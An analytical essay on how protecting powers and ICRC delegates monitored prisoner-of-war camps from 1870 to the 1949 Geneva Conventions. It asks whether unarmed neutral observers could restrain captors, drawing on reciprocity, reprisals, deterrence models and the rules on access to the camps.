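# Protecting Powers and Red Cross Camp Visits: Can a Neutral Observer Restrain a Captor?

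## Who watched over prisoners of war, and how the system arose

A prisoner of war is a member of a state's armed forces whom the enemy captures in a war between states, and who has a right to treatment set by treaty. The state that holds him is the detaining power, or captor, and the state he served is his home state. In the wars of the twentieth century, diplomats of neutral states and delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private body based in Geneva, inspected the camps on the prisoners' behalf. They also reported on the camps and helped letters and food reach the prisoners. They could not use force to make a captor comply.

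Prisoners of war needed such visitors because they depended on their enemy for nearly everything. Under the Hague Regulations, the rules of land warfare that states agreed in 1899 and revised in 1907, the captor had to house and feed its prisoners and treat them humanely, but it could also put them to work and punish them under its own laws. Wylie and Cameron (2018), in *The impact of the First World War on the law governing the treatment of prisoners*, point out that the home state kept some authority only over parole, the release of a prisoner on his promise not to fight again. A government at war could not send its own officials into enemy country to see how its captured men were living, so it had to rely on others to visit them.

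### The protecting power and the ICRC

A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one belligerent's interests and nationals in enemy territory. A ministerial answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2003) described it as a state that safeguards one party's interests in its relations with the other. The home state chooses the neutral, and the captor must agree. The neutral works through its own embassy in the enemy capital, where it may guard the absent state's buildings, help stranded civilians, pass on messages and ask after prisoners. Two enemies may choose different protecting powers, but they have often chosen the same one. That state's diplomats then work in both countries, looking after each side's people in the other's territory.

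Unlike a protecting power, the ICRC acts for no belligerent. It began as the small committee of Genevans that founded the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, the 1864 treaty on wounded soldiers. According to the ICRC's *The composition of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, its members have always chosen their own successors from among Swiss citizens. It is also distinct from the national Red Cross societies, such as the British or the German, which belong to their own countries. Its statutes, as the ICRC quotes them, give this private institution the unusual public role of working for the faithful application of the law of war and receiving complaints about breaches.

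Protecting powers and the ICRC also had different grounds for being in a camp. A protecting power drew its standing from an old diplomatic custom in which neutral states offered their "good offices" to governments that no longer spoke to each other. The ICRC and other relief bodies, as Wylie and Cameron explain, based their right to act on humanitarian grounds and on the clauses of the Hague Regulations about relief societies. A diplomat from a protecting power could therefore raise a complaint with the captor on behalf of another government. An ICRC delegate represented no government and needed the captor's agreement for almost everything he did, though he could also try to help people whom no state represented. During the Korean War, the committee declared that the Red Cross must bring help "instead of passing judgement".

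### Reciprocity, retaliation and reprisal

A home state could also try to protect its captured men through its treatment of the enemy prisoners it usually held. Reciprocity means treating the enemy's prisoners as well or as badly as the enemy treats one's own. Retaliation means treating the enemy's prisoners more harshly in response to the treatment of one's own. Threatening retaliation can work even if the state never carries it out.

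Wylie and Cameron define a reprisal as a normally unlawful act that a state commits in response to an earlier unlawful act, with the aim of making the offender obey the law again. In 1928 the arbitrators in the *Naulilaa* case, a dispute between Portugal and Germany over events of 1914, set three conditions for a lawful reprisal. The other side must have broken an existing rule, the injured state must have announced what it would do if the breach went on, and its measures must be proportionate to the wrong. These conditions were hard to apply in wartime because no independent body could rule quickly on whether a breach had happened, so each government judged its own case. The punishment also fell on prisoners who had not committed the breach and could not end it. Belligerents also used the word "reprisal" to excuse cruelty that had little to do with enforcing the law.

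Even so, reprisals were almost the only sanction available. In 1914, international law did not forbid them against prisoners. The Hague Regulations set out how a captor should behave but not how anyone would check. According to Wylie and Cameron, compliance depended on each state's own laws and military regulations and on the fear of reprisals.

### From 1870 to 1914

The modern protecting power dates from the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. The belligerents expelled one another's diplomats and restricted enemy nationals, and each asked a neutral country to look after its people left behind. The United States acted for the North German Confederation in France, and Britain acted for France. Elihu Washburne, the American minister in Paris, arranged for some 30,000 North German subjects to leave France in the opening days of the war. When the siege of Paris began, he had to feed 3,000 German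 civilians still in the city. The people in his care were civilians, not prisoners of war. Germany held about 380,000 French soldiers by January 1871, and the ICRC says it first concerned itself with prisoners during this war.

Protecting powers took on work for prisoners gradually, and always by consent. In the war of 1894–95, China and Japan both chose the United States as their protecting power, the first time one neutral had served two enemies. In 1898 the United States, at war with Spain, asked for neutral inspection of prison camps. The South African War of 1899–1902 showed how little a protecting power could insist on. The Boer republics refused to let American diplomats pass British government money to British prisoners, and the Netherlands, acting for the Boers, failed to obtain an exchange of prisoners' names.

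Oversight of prisoners worked better in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Russia and Japan exchanged lists of prisoners through France and the United States, their respective protecting powers, and neutral diplomats visited places of detention and submitted formal reports. The later system had the same basic features. But this monitoring took place only because the two governments allowed it, and other states had not widely recognised the practice when war broke out in 1914.

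### The First World War and the inspections of 1915

Nobody had planned for captivity on the scale that followed. Estimates of the number of prisoners run from 6.6 to 9 million. Austria-Hungary lost a third of its soldiers to captivity, and Russia a fifth. Captivity lasted for years, and the captors came to depend on prisoners' labour. Allegations of ill-treatment soon became a staple of wartime propaganda, and the governments exchanging them had no trusted way to check which were true.

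The United States was well placed to help because it was neutral and held mandates from Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire. In early 1915 its embassies in Berlin and London set up formal inspection programmes for British prisoners in Germany and German prisoners in Britain. They also persuaded both host governments to let embassy staff talk confidentially with the prisoners' representatives. Each government that opened its camps to the Americans could expect its own captured men to receive the same visits. The arrangement, which a contemporary quoted by Wylie and Cameron called the "wedge of a tolerated practice", spread quickly to other theatres of the war. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, smaller neutrals, chiefly Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands, took over its mandates.

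The ICRC had meanwhile grown rapidly. According to its archive guide, it was still a local philanthropic society in the summer of 1914, with fewer than a dozen members and little money. Its official mandate in the Geneva Convention covered the sick and wounded and their medical staff, but in 1912 a Red Cross conference in Washington had also given it the tasks of tracing prisoners, informing their relatives and sending relief to the camps. On that basis it announced the opening of the International Prisoners of War Agency on 27 August 1914. By the end of the year 1,200 people were working there, sorting lists of captured men and answering desperate families. ICRC delegates also began to visit camps, which they had not done in any earlier war, and the committee published their observations.

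Neither the diplomats nor the delegates ended reprisals. On 12 July 1916 the ICRC appealed to the belligerents to give them up, but reprisals continued until the last days of the fighting, and governments often cited the inspectors' reports to justify them. American officials worked for almost three years to eliminate reprisals against prisoners, but in December 1917 the United States, by then a belligerent itself, suspended payments to captured German officers because Berlin would not base them on German army pay.

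### The conventions of 1929 and 1949

In 1929 a conference in Geneva adopted a separate convention on prisoners of war, which wrote neutral supervision into a treaty and gave prisoners the right to complain to the neutral representatives. Article 2 forbade reprisals against prisoners. Britain wanted to keep reprisals in some form, but only Turkey and Japan supported it. The delegates were cautious about every other kind of enforcement. They declined to send violators before the Council of the League of Nations or the Permanent Court of International Justice, and they voted down an American proposal that protecting powers should investigate breaches and publish the results.

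States formally gave up retaliation in the same document in which they accepted inspection. The legal scholar Frits Kalshoven suggested that they trusted inspection to replace retaliation. Wylie and Cameron are not persuaded, because the minutes are too terse to show why the delegates accepted the ban so readily. A wish not to seem less humane than others appears to have played a part. The ban changed only what was lawful, so a government that held enemy prisoners could still hurt them, and its enemy knew this.

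About seventy per cent of prisoners in the Second World War had no third-party protection, according to Wylie and Crossland (2016), *The Korean War and the post-war prisoners of war (POW) regime, 1945-1956*. That figure includes most of the Soviet, German, Polish and Asian prisoners whose captors refused neutral visitors. British and American prisoners in Germany mostly fared better. American diplomats looked after British prisoners there until December 1941, when Swiss diplomats took over, and ICRC delegates also visited. Even so, in early 1944 the Germans summarily executed Allied airmen who had escaped from a camp. Outside the prisoner-of-war camps, Wylie and Crossland note, the ICRC interceded for some civilian internees and camp inmates whom no protecting power could reach. Yet the ICRC itself counts its failure to help the victims of the Nazi concentration and death camps among the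 greatest stains on its history.

Governments responded with more supervision in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which extended the protecting power's role to every class of war victim, including civilians, and required states to apply the rules under its "scrutiny". The prisoner-of-war convention alone gave the protecting power duties in 34 of 143 articles. The drafters also created what Wylie and Crossland call a "hierarchy of protection". If no protecting power was available, the captor had to ask another neutral state or an impartial organisation to take its place. If that failed, the captor had to accept a humanitarian body such as the ICRC.

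States then largely stopped using the institution they had just strengthened. Neither side appointed a protecting power in the Korean War, which began within a year of the signing. Britain, France and Egypt used them in the Suez crisis of 1956, but Wylie and Crossland, writing sixty years later, counted only three further uses. Governments had found advantages in refusing to recognise an enemy and in limiting inspectors' powers. The ICRC filled much of the gap and, according to its legal casebook, has come to be recognised as the protecting power's substitute. It was experienced and persistent, but it was not the agent of a government and did not want to act as a judge.

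### Two causes at once

The best-documented successes come from the camps where Germany held British and American prisoners. Wylie and Crossland report that most of the British protests American diplomats lodged in Berlin before December 1941 received satisfactory replies. They argue that even the Third Reich sometimes moderated its conduct because of how an inspection report might read, and that atrocities against these prisoners were rare in large part because Swiss diplomats and ICRC delegates were present.

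This may well be right, but Britain and the United States also held German prisoners. A commandant in Germany who repaired a barracks after a Swiss visit may have cared what the Swiss or his own superiors thought. His government may equally have feared for Germans in British or American camps. Inspection reports contributed to both pressures, since London and Washington also learned from them when there was something to retaliate for. The two pressures also tended to occur together. A home state that still had a working government and an army in the field could appoint a protecting power and take prisoners of its own, whereas a state that the enemy had overrun was likely to lose both abilities. Poland was in this position after its defeat in 1939. Berlin turned away the Swedish diplomats who tried to protect Polish prisoners, on the ground that Poland no longer existed.

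A simple comparison of prisoners who received neutral visits with prisoners who did not will therefore credit the visitors with some restraint that came from the captor's fear for its own men in enemy hands. It may also hide cases in which the threat of retaliation worked only because a neutral supplied facts that both sides believed. It is hard to establish how much neutral visitors could achieve when the enemy held few or none of the captor's men, and how much fear for those men restrained the captor when no neutral visited.

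## How an observer without force could restrain a captor

A delegate who found prisoners going hungry could report it and argue with the commandant, but he could not punish anyone. If the food then improved, either he had persuaded the captor or the captor was worried about what others would do with the information. Those others could be the enemy, the captor's own government, the public and neutral states, or a court after the war. A visitor without force might therefore restrain a captor in five ways, through any of these four audiences or directly through persuasion and help.

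### Telling the enemy the truth

A home state has a strong motive to act on news from the camps, and if it holds enemy prisoners it also has the means, but it cannot see into the camps. The political scientist James Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, calls this uncertainty "noise" and compares it to that in a cartel whose members can see only the market price. If the price falls, one member may have secretly overproduced or demand may have dropped, and the others must decide whether to punish without knowing which. A government that hears of deaths among its captured men faces the same problem. The captor may have ordered the neglect, a camp commander may have acted on his own, or supplies may have run out. Sometimes the home state's own forces are responsible, as when American submarines in the Second World War sank Japanese ships carrying American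 prisoners.

A neutral visitor can reduce this uncertainty. If he confirms abuse, the captor can no longer count on hiding it, and the home state knows what to retaliate for. If he finds that a rumour is false, he removes a reason for retaliation. Wylie and Cameron describe wartime agreements that required four weeks' notice before a reprisal, a delay that would give a neutral visitor time to investigate.

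Accurate information can prevent a mistaken reprisal only if the government considering the reprisal wants the truth. The historian Isabel Hull, whom Wylie and Cameron cite, argues that the French tended to base reprisals on neutral inspection reports, while the Germans tended to rely on their army's unverified suspicions. In 1916 and 1917 Germany put about 30,000 French prisoners in harsh "reprisal camps" to make France move German prisoners out of North Africa. ICRC delegates apparently thought that conditions in the French camps in Morocco broke no law, and the ICRC's president reminded the French of the delegates' reports, hoping that publicity might change German policy. But there is evidence that Berlin cared less about its men's health than about the damage to German prestige in front of the local population, a complaint that a favourable report on the camps could not settle.

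This route also works only inside the camp. According to Morrow, a soldier is most at risk of being killed between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area behind the lines. A neutral observer is unlikely to help him during that time, because there is too much to watch and the observer would be in danger.

### Telling the captor's capital what its commandants do

Some abuse goes against the wishes of the captor's own government. Camp commanders and guards can act on their own, and soldiers seldom report their comrades. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), draft chapters of a later book, models a government that first decides how closely to watch its soldiers. The soldiers then decide whether to break the rules, and the government punishes the offenders it catches. The government watches closely enough to deter violations if watching takes few resources,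 but does better to ignore them if it takes many.

Applied to prison camps, this model implies that a delegate could change a government's behaviour without threatening it. He brings the government information from outside the chain of command with little effort or expense on its part, so a government that had tolerated abuse because it was hard to detect might now find it worth stopping. Morrow also draws on research about ethnic conflict to argue that each side should punish its own offenders. An army can identify the offender among its soldiers more easily than its enemy can, and it can punish him personally. If the enemy punishes him, his comrades may retaliate.

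A delegate's report to the captor's government can help only if that government disapproves of the abuse and controls the men responsible. Wylie and Cameron note that during the First World War, local military authorities often obstructed camp visits and regarded themselves as outside the political chain of command. Where the government itself has ordered the abuse, a delegate has nothing to reveal to it, so no report to Berlin would have saved the captured Soviet commissars whom German troops had orders to execute.

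### Informing publics and neutral states

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the penalties leaders suffer when people watching them disapprove. In Morrow's two examples, other states may stop trusting the promises of a government that breaks a treaty, and interested groups at home may try to remove leaders who do not keep the state's obligations. A neutral report can set off either reaction because it is more believable than an accusation from the enemy.

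How much a captor fears such reactions depends on what it wants from the people watching. Japan treated Russian prisoners well in 1904–05 and German prisoners well in the First World War, partly to win sympathy among the Western powers. It gave up this policy in the Second World War, when it was fighting several of those powers. The structure of government also matters. Late in the First World War, the German High Command decided on reprisals instead of the civilian ministries, and Wylie and Cameron think this made the decisions less sensitive to public anxiety than decisions made in London and Paris.

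Retaliation can also work through public opinion. People usually care more about their own captured men than about the enemy's. Germany relied on this when it let uncensored letters from the reprisal camps reach the prisoners' families in France. It wanted the families to press the French government to change its policy, and in this case the tactic succeeded. A historian who found only that public pressure had moved the French government might credit an outside audience with a result that Germany had obtained by hurting French prisoners.

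### Leaving a record for later trials

A camp report may become evidence after the war, but that prospect restrains an officer during the war only if he believes that his side may lose, that a court will be able to try him and that the record will survive. The trials at Leipzig and Istanbul after the First World War gave him little reason to worry. The chairman of the British Red Cross spoke afterwards of the "impossibility of securing adequate punishment for those guilty". Morrow adds that few wars end with the occupation of the defeated state, and occupation is what gives investigators access to archives and suspects. The victors of 1945 held trials, but states had not previously recognised such tribunals as part of the prisoner-of-war system.

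Even an officer with good reason to expect a trial may ignore that prospect. Morrow describes how a group of Japanese officers at Fukuoka heard the emperor announce the surrender on 15 August 1945, then took seventeen captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. An American commission convicted the officers in 1948. The case suggests that we shouldn't assume men in such a position weigh the consequences, though it doesn't test the effect of camp visits because there was no neutral observer at Fukuoka. The prospect of trials also gives a captor a motive to keep delegates out if it expects them to give evidence.

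### Persuading or helping the captor directly

Finally, a delegate can influence the captor directly, without a third party, by explaining what the convention requires, suggesting an inexpensive repair, or showing a commandant that harsh treatment works against his own interests. The Germans eventually improved the food and housing of Soviet prisoners in their mines and shortened their hours because, Morrow writes, they could not otherwise get any valuable work out of them. If the Germans had admitted a delegate, he might have been able to make that argument earlier.

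Decent treatment also requires money and food, which tempts a captor to provide less. Towards the end of the First World War, German rations for prisoners fell as low as half a pound of bread a day, and many British, French and American prisoners lived on packages from their home countries. Such relief reduces what a captor must supply to keep prisoners alive. But it can also improve prisoners' lives without restraining the captor, who may behave exactly as before while somebody else feeds them.

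### A simple model of deterrence

A small model helps to show how these routes fit together. It is an illustration and does not come from the historical literature. Suppose that a captor refrains from abuse if

p(R + A) > g

where p is the chance that the abuse becomes known, R is what the captor would then lose through retaliation, A is what it would lose through the reactions of outside audiences, and g is what it gains from the abuse. Outside audiences here include the captor's own superiors and later courts as well as the public and neutral states. An observer raises p. A delegate who persuades the captor or brings supplies lowers g.

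Let g be 1, R be 4 and A be 1. The captor then refrains if p is greater than 0.2, so an observer who raises the chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the captor's decision. If the enemy holds no prisoners and cannot retaliate, R is 0. No value of p is then enough if A is still 1, because even certain exposure would only cancel the captor's gain. If A rises to 2 and R stays at 0, the captor refrains once p is greater than 0.5. An observer can therefore restrain a captor without any retaliation, but only if outside audiences matter enough to the captor and exposure is fairly likely.

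In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner summarises Morrow's book-length argument that governments obey the laws of war chiefly when enemy retaliation would outweigh any temporary gain from a violation.

False accusations weaken the deterrent because a captor may suffer the same losses even if it abuses no one. If there is a chance q that the enemy and everybody else will wrongly blame a captor that has behaved well, the condition becomes (p − q)(R + A) > g. With R at 4, A at 1 and g at 1 again, a p of 0.5 is more than enough to deter abuse when q is 0. If q is 0.4, the left side falls to 0.5 and the captor does better by abusing its prisoners. A delegate who clears an innocent captor strengthens the deterrent by lowering q.

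### Mistakes and feuds

Misreadings can also start a cycle of reprisals that neither side wanted. Under strict tit-for-tat, where each side copies the other's last move, a single mistake can lead to a series of reprisals back and forth. Suppose two captors treat their prisoners properly but retaliate at once for anything that looks like abuse, and each has an independent 0.1 chance per round of misreading the other. The chance of at least one mistake in a round is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so the first mistaken reprisal comes after about 5 rounds on average. If a trusted observer cuts each captor's chance of misreading to 0.01, the average wait is about 50 rounds.

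Morrow argues that governments facing noise do better to agree on "bright lines" and respond only to large violations than to answer every apparent breach. The detailed standards in the prisoner-of-war treaties help to draw these lines. But because many violations then go unpunished, the punishments that do come must be disproportionately severe to deter as well as an immediate response would. The enemy may make no effort to control its soldiers if a government underreacts, and overreacting may provoke a new round of reprisals. Better information from neutral visitors should ease this choice, because a government that can tell real abuse from rumour has less need to overlook violations or to punish them so severely.

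### Judges with records but no police

The best-known formal account of an informant without force concerns medieval trade. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how merchants from distant towns could trust one another when no state could enforce their contracts. They modelled each deal as a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each, but each is tempted to cheat because a cheat who meets an honest trader earns α, which is more than 1, while the victim loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

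Traders can stay honest even when no two of them meet twice, provided they all know how everyone else has behaved and value future profits highly enough, because a cheat's next partner will punish him. If they know only about their own deals and never meet the same partner again, cheating is the only equilibrium.

Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps records. Before a deal, a trader can pay a fee Q to ask whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. A trader who has asked and is then cheated can bring a complaint at a cost C, and the judge awards him damages J. The cheat is free to refuse to pay. If he does, the judge records it, and later partners who ask about him will not deal with him honestly. Honest trade is an equilibrium if J is at least C and

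(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ α − 1

where δ is the weight a trader gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's, and f(J) is what paying the damages costs the cheat. The expression on the left is the value of all his future honest trade, which he loses if he refuses to pay. The damages must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable and complaining worthwhile, but not so large that a cheat would rather leave the market. In one of their examples cheating pays seven times as much as honest dealing, a query uses up a third of the honest profit and half of any damages disappears in the transfer. Honesty still holds if δ is 0.9.

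The judge in this model has no police, but his knowledge matters because other traders will act on it. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that the judges only made reputation work better as a means of enforcement and did not replace it. Morrow cites their paper in proposing that a neutral who collects and shares information can ease the monitoring of prisoners of war, provided the two sides can find one and have reasons to answer his questions.

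The judge himself could demand bribes from traders by threatening to record false judgments. Milgrom and colleagues show that he may refrain because traders who refuse to pay will also stop consulting him, and he would lose their fees. They thought it would be harder to stop him from taking money from real cheats to hide their records. A neutral inspector is similarly tempted to soften his report on a bad camp so that the captor will let him back in.

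The history behind the merchant example is in dispute. The model draws on the Champagne fairs, trading fairs of twelfth- and thirteenth-century France. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts there. Even Milgrom and colleagues say the fairs controlled entry and locked up merchants caught cheating. Their mathematics does not depend on the fairs, but the fairs are weak evidence that records alone ever kept traders honest. War also differs from a market because a cheating merchant could lose the business of a whole community, whereas a captor may have only one enemy able to retaliate, and needs that enemy's good behaviour only until the war ends.

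### Does observation replace retaliation or work through it?

In the inequality, p multiplies both R and A, so knowledge of abuse restrains a captor only if the captor stands to lose something as a result. Better observation can still make a milder threat sufficient. With g and A both at 1, R must exceed 4 if p is 0.2, but only 1 if p is 0.5. Inspection can replace retaliation altogether only when A is greater than g. The hope that Kalshoven attributed to the drafters of the 1929 convention, that inspection would replace reprisals, is therefore reasonable for a captor with a lot to lose from outside disapproval or little to gain from abuse. For other captors, inspection would still depend on the threat of reprisals, which the convention had outlawed.

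That threat also changes during a war. In Morrow's model, the temptation to break an agreement is greatest when one side is about to win, because it need not fear retaliation from a beaten enemy. R then falls, however well the neutral does his job. If a captor is so determined that g is larger than R and A together, an accurate report will not stop the abuse and may provoke reprisals.

This does not mean that the observer should have force of his own. Morrow doubts that an international agency with the power to judge and punish violations could collect evidence better than an army that wanted to control its own men. He also suspects that armies would feel less obliged to discipline their soldiers if that were someone else's job.

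### What the model leaves out, and what would test it

The inequality describes only captors that weigh gains against losses, and some do not. Morrow allows for soldiers who will not commit violations even when they expect no response from the other side. Governments may also follow the rules out of conscience, respect for law or military habit. The United States generally kept its treaty obligations towards Japanese prisoners even though Japan did not do the same. An observer does little to restrain such a captor, but he can find mistakes that it would want to correct.

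Not every government suffers when the enemy mistreats its captured soldiers. In August 1941 Stalin declared that Soviet soldiers who surrendered were traitors. Leaders with this attitude may lose little from retaliation, however many of their men the enemy holds. Some may even welcome it, because soldiers who fear captivity fight on. R therefore depends on both how many of the captor's men the enemy holds and how much the captor values them.

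The inequality also has a single p, although different people learn different things. A ministry may receive a full confidential report that newspapers never see. The order in which people learned of an abuse can therefore help test the theory by indicating whose reaction mattered. An improvement after a visit can't show this by itself, because all five routes predict it.

| Route | What would support it | What else could explain the same change |
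|---|---|---|
| The enemy learns the truth | The captor's officials cite the danger to their own captured men, or the enemy drops a planned reprisal after a neutral finds the allegation false | The captor was also worried about neutral opinion |
| The capital learns about its commandants | The capital orders a change after a confidential report that the enemy has not seen | The capital expected the enemy to find out |
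| Publics and neutral states learn | Treatment improves after publication although the enemy holds few or none of the captor's men | Supplies improved at the same time |
| A record remains for trials | Officers mention future courts in wartime papers and change their conduct | Defeat was near and they wanted better treatment for themselves |
| The delegate persuades or helps | The commandant makes a lasting change on the spot, before any report goes out | He expected a bad report to reach his superiors |

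## Getting access: appointment, consent and the prisoners no one could visit

All five routes require someone to enter the camp. A neutral state could do so as a protecting power only if the home state chose it and asked it to act, it accepted, and the captor agreed to admit it. An ICRC delegate needed only the captor's consent.

### Who had to agree

*Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* (1961) quotes the jurist Erik Castrén, who described a protecting power as a kind of caretaker or intermediary. The home state could ask this neutral for services but could not demand them, and the neutral could refuse requests that harmed its own interests or infringed the enemy's rights. This independence probably made neutrals easier for captors to accept, but it also meant that a government whose men were suffering could not force the neutral to press their case.

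A neutral that both enemies had chosen was in a stronger position. Switzerland represented 34 belligerents in 1945, often on both sides of the same war. Jean Pictet, the ICRC lawyer who edited its first commentary on the 1949 conventions, thought such a neutral became "a kind of umpire" and could appeal directly to reciprocity. If a German commandant turned a Swiss diplomat away, for example, the Swiss could remind Berlin that other Swiss diplomats were visiting German prisoners in Britain.

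The captor also had a say in who visited. The protecting power could use diplomats already working in the enemy capital, but the captor had to approve any extra delegates it appointed. A draft of the 1949 convention would have made captors give "serious grounds" for rejecting a delegate, but the diplomatic conference deleted this requirement. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* defends the deletion by arguing that a state need not explain why it refuses an ordinary diplomat either. That is correct as diplomatic law, but the deletion lets a captor reject an experienced or critical inspector without saying why.

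### Trading access

Before 1929 no general treaty gave a protecting power the right to enter a camp, so belligerents bargained over visits. Germany restricted them tightly at the start of the First World War, but by 1916 American diplomats had persuaded it to drop most of the restrictions. At Copenhagen on 2 November 1917, Austria-Hungary, Germany, Romania and Russia arranged to admit delegates of the protecting powers "on the Basis of Reciprocity". Britain and the Ottoman Empire agreed on camp visits the following month. The United States and Germany negotiated an agreement that mentioned the protecting power in at least 25 paragraphs, but did not sign it until 11 November 1918, the day of the armistice.

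When the United States entered the war in 1917, its Secretary of War argued that Germany had no right to send Swiss officials into American camps unless a treaty granted it. By then, American diplomats had been visiting German camps for two years without such a treaty. According to *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power*, President Wilson apparently overruled the Secretary, and Swiss officials inspected the camps.

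Because belligerents exchanged visits for visits, neutrals were more likely to reach prisoners whose captor also had something to lose from retaliation.

### The right to visit in 1929

Article 86 of the 1929 convention turned the practice into a right. Representatives of the protecting power could go to "any place, without exception" where a captor interned prisoners, and could generally interview them without witnesses. Other articles allowed the protecting power to receive prisoners' complaints, confer with their representatives and look after prisoners on trial. The captor had to make the visitors' work easier "so far as possible", but its military authorities were entitled to notice of each visit.

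These rights existed only if there was a protecting power to use them. Article 86 referred to the "possibility of collaboration" by protecting powers. It did not oblige a belligerent to appoint or accept one, and the convention provided no replacement if a neutral lost its mandate. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* cites words such as "mediation" and "good offices" elsewhere in the convention as evidence that the drafters meant to preserve existing practice rather than create a new one. The drafters rejected the ICRC's suggestion that it should itself be responsible for seeing that states complied.

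### Prisoners without a protecting power

In 1939 Germany refused to let Sweden protect Polish prisoners, claiming that Poland had ceased to exist. The refusal exposed the weakness of this arrangement, which was that a protecting power represents a state, so a captor could exclude it by claiming that the state no longer existed. A Polish government carried on in exile, but the convention gave no outside body the power to decide whether it still represented Poland. Germany later took a similar position on Yugoslavia, on Belgium and France after their armistices of 1940, on the Free French, and on Italy after Mussolini's fall in 1943.

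Some 1.8 million French prisoners remained in Germany after the armistice. Berlin grudgingly let the Vichy government, rather than a protecting power, represent them through its own minister, Georges Scapini. In effect, the home state was inspecting the camps itself. Wylie and Crossland attribute the concession to Germany's wish for French prisoners and workers in the Reich to support Vichy. Scapini had less authority than the convention gave a protecting power. His government also depended on Germany, which occupied much of France, so he had little to bargain with if the Germans ignored him. His mission is evidence that a captor may grant access for reasons other than reciprocity, but also that an observer admitted this way may be weak.

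The Soviet Union, by contrast, still had a government, an army and German prisoners, but it had not joined the 1929 convention. When Italy proposed that the two sides apply the convention reciprocally, Moscow answered that the Hague Regulations already covered all the main questions of captivity. Those regulations did not mention protecting powers. Yet Wylie and Crossland report that Moscow tried to enlist Swedish protection after July 1941, and they connect the failure of that attempt with the disastrous death rates among prisoners on both sides of the eastern front. It is unclear how far the Soviet government would have opened its own camps in return. Inspection might have saved some prisoners, though probably not the captured commissars.

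Japan admitted neutrals but allowed them to do little. It had signed the 1929 convention without ratifying it, and promised to apply its rules *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes). Wylie and Crossland explain that it applied them selectively. It usually denied non-western prisoners any outside assistance. European prisoners were eligible for visits in principle, but Japan tightly restricted travel by neutral diplomats and by delegates of the ICRC and the YMCA, another relief organisation, so most prisoners had to survive without outside help. Practice varied from one theatre to another. Japan relied on Spain, Sweden and Switzerland to look after its own interests in the United States, but having neutrals at work on both sides did not guarantee equal access.

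The ICRC estimated that 70 per cent of prisoners went without protection, but sources differ on what kind. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power*, which takes the figure from the French lawyer Paul de la Pradelle, says these prisoners lacked the services of a protecting power, while Wylie and Crossland describe them as beyond the reach of any third party. These are different claims, because the ICRC sometimes reached people whom no protecting power could help, and in the Far East it probably did more for prisoners than the protecting power did. The figure is therefore a better guide to how often the diplomatic system broke down than to how many prisoners never saw a neutral visitor.

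### Closing the gaps in 1949

The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, on prisoners of war, was meant to ensure that every prisoner would have somebody to visit him. Article 8 gives protecting powers their duty of "scrutiny". It also lets them use consular staff, which Australia proposed and the conference accepted unanimously.

Article 10 sets out the fallbacks, in order, for prisoners who for whatever reason have no protecting power or lose the one they had. The captor must first seek a substitute to take on all the functions the convention gives a protecting power. The last resort is a humanitarian body such as the ICRC, which takes on only the humanitarian functions. Wylie and Crossland note that the ICRC did not want the political functions because it feared they would interfere with its traditional work.

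The article also blocks a repeat of the Scapini mission. States may not set aside the article's rules by special agreement when military events, especially occupation, have limited one state's freedom to negotiate.

Two more articles support these arrangements. Article 9 preserves the ICRC's freedom to offer help, with the parties' consent, whether or not there is a protecting power. Under Article 11, titled "Conciliation Procedure" in the ICRC's *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention*, protecting powers are expected to help settle disagreements about how to apply the convention. They may propose that the two sides meet, on neutral territory if necessary.

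Article 126 governs the visits themselves. Its rules are stricter than those of 1929 in most respects, but they give the captor an explicit ground for delay.

| Question | 1929 convention | Third Geneva Convention of 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Where may visitors go? | Any place where the captor interns prisoners | All places where prisoners may be, including prisons, workplaces and stopping points during transfers |
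| May they talk to prisoners alone? | Yes, "as a general rule" | Yes, with no such qualification |
| Who decides how often they come and how long they stay? | No rule | The captor may not restrict either |
| May the captor refuse a visit? | No stated ground | Only for imperative military necessity, as an exceptional and temporary measure |
| What rights do ICRC delegates have? | They may work with the belligerents' consent | The same visiting rights as a protecting power, if the captor approves the delegates |
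| What if no protecting power acts? | No rule | The captor must seek a substitute, then a humanitarian body |

The Soviet delegation proposed barring protecting powers from infringing the captor's sovereignty or acting against its security or military requirements. Japan and Romania had taken much the same position in 1929. Most delegations thought the Soviet proposal unnecessary, because a state that joined the convention had freely accepted supervision. Under the compromise, a protecting power's delegates must "take account of the imperative necessities of security" of the state in which they work. But this leaves the captor to judge its own security needs, so the captor can present an unwelcome inspection as a danger.

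### Who should choose the substitute

The home state normally selects its protecting power, but under Article 10 the captor selects the substitute. All the Communist states, together with Portugal, entered a reservation, meaning that they accepted the treaty but not this part of it. They would not recognise a captor's request to a neutral state or a humanitarian organisation unless the prisoners' own government consented.

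Many western writers were suspicious of the reservation. *Prisoners of War and the Protecting Power* argues that it had a valid basis, since a home state that still exists should choose its own representative. Otherwise a captor might reject every neutral its enemy proposed and then appoint one that suited it better. Soviet delegates told the conference that they only wanted to limit the captor's choice to cases where no home state existed.

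The wording of the reservation goes further than that explanation. It makes no exception for prisoners whose government no longer exists, although Article 10 had most obviously been written for them. It also allows an existing government to block visits to its own men. A leadership that regarded surrender as treason, as Stalin's did in 1941, might not want anyone to look after them. Requiring the home state's consent protects prisoners from an inspector who answers to the captor, but it leaves them dependent on a government that may have abandoned them.

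France had a different solution in case the next war left no neutral states. Its lead delegate, Cahen-Salvador, proposed a "high international committee" of thirty distinguished lawyers, elder statesmen and other public figures, which would meet at the start of a war and supervise the convention. The conference rejected the plan, partly because nobody could explain how the committee would work without neutral states. In a war that had drawn in even Switzerland, its members would still need a safe place to meet and permission to cross hostile borders.

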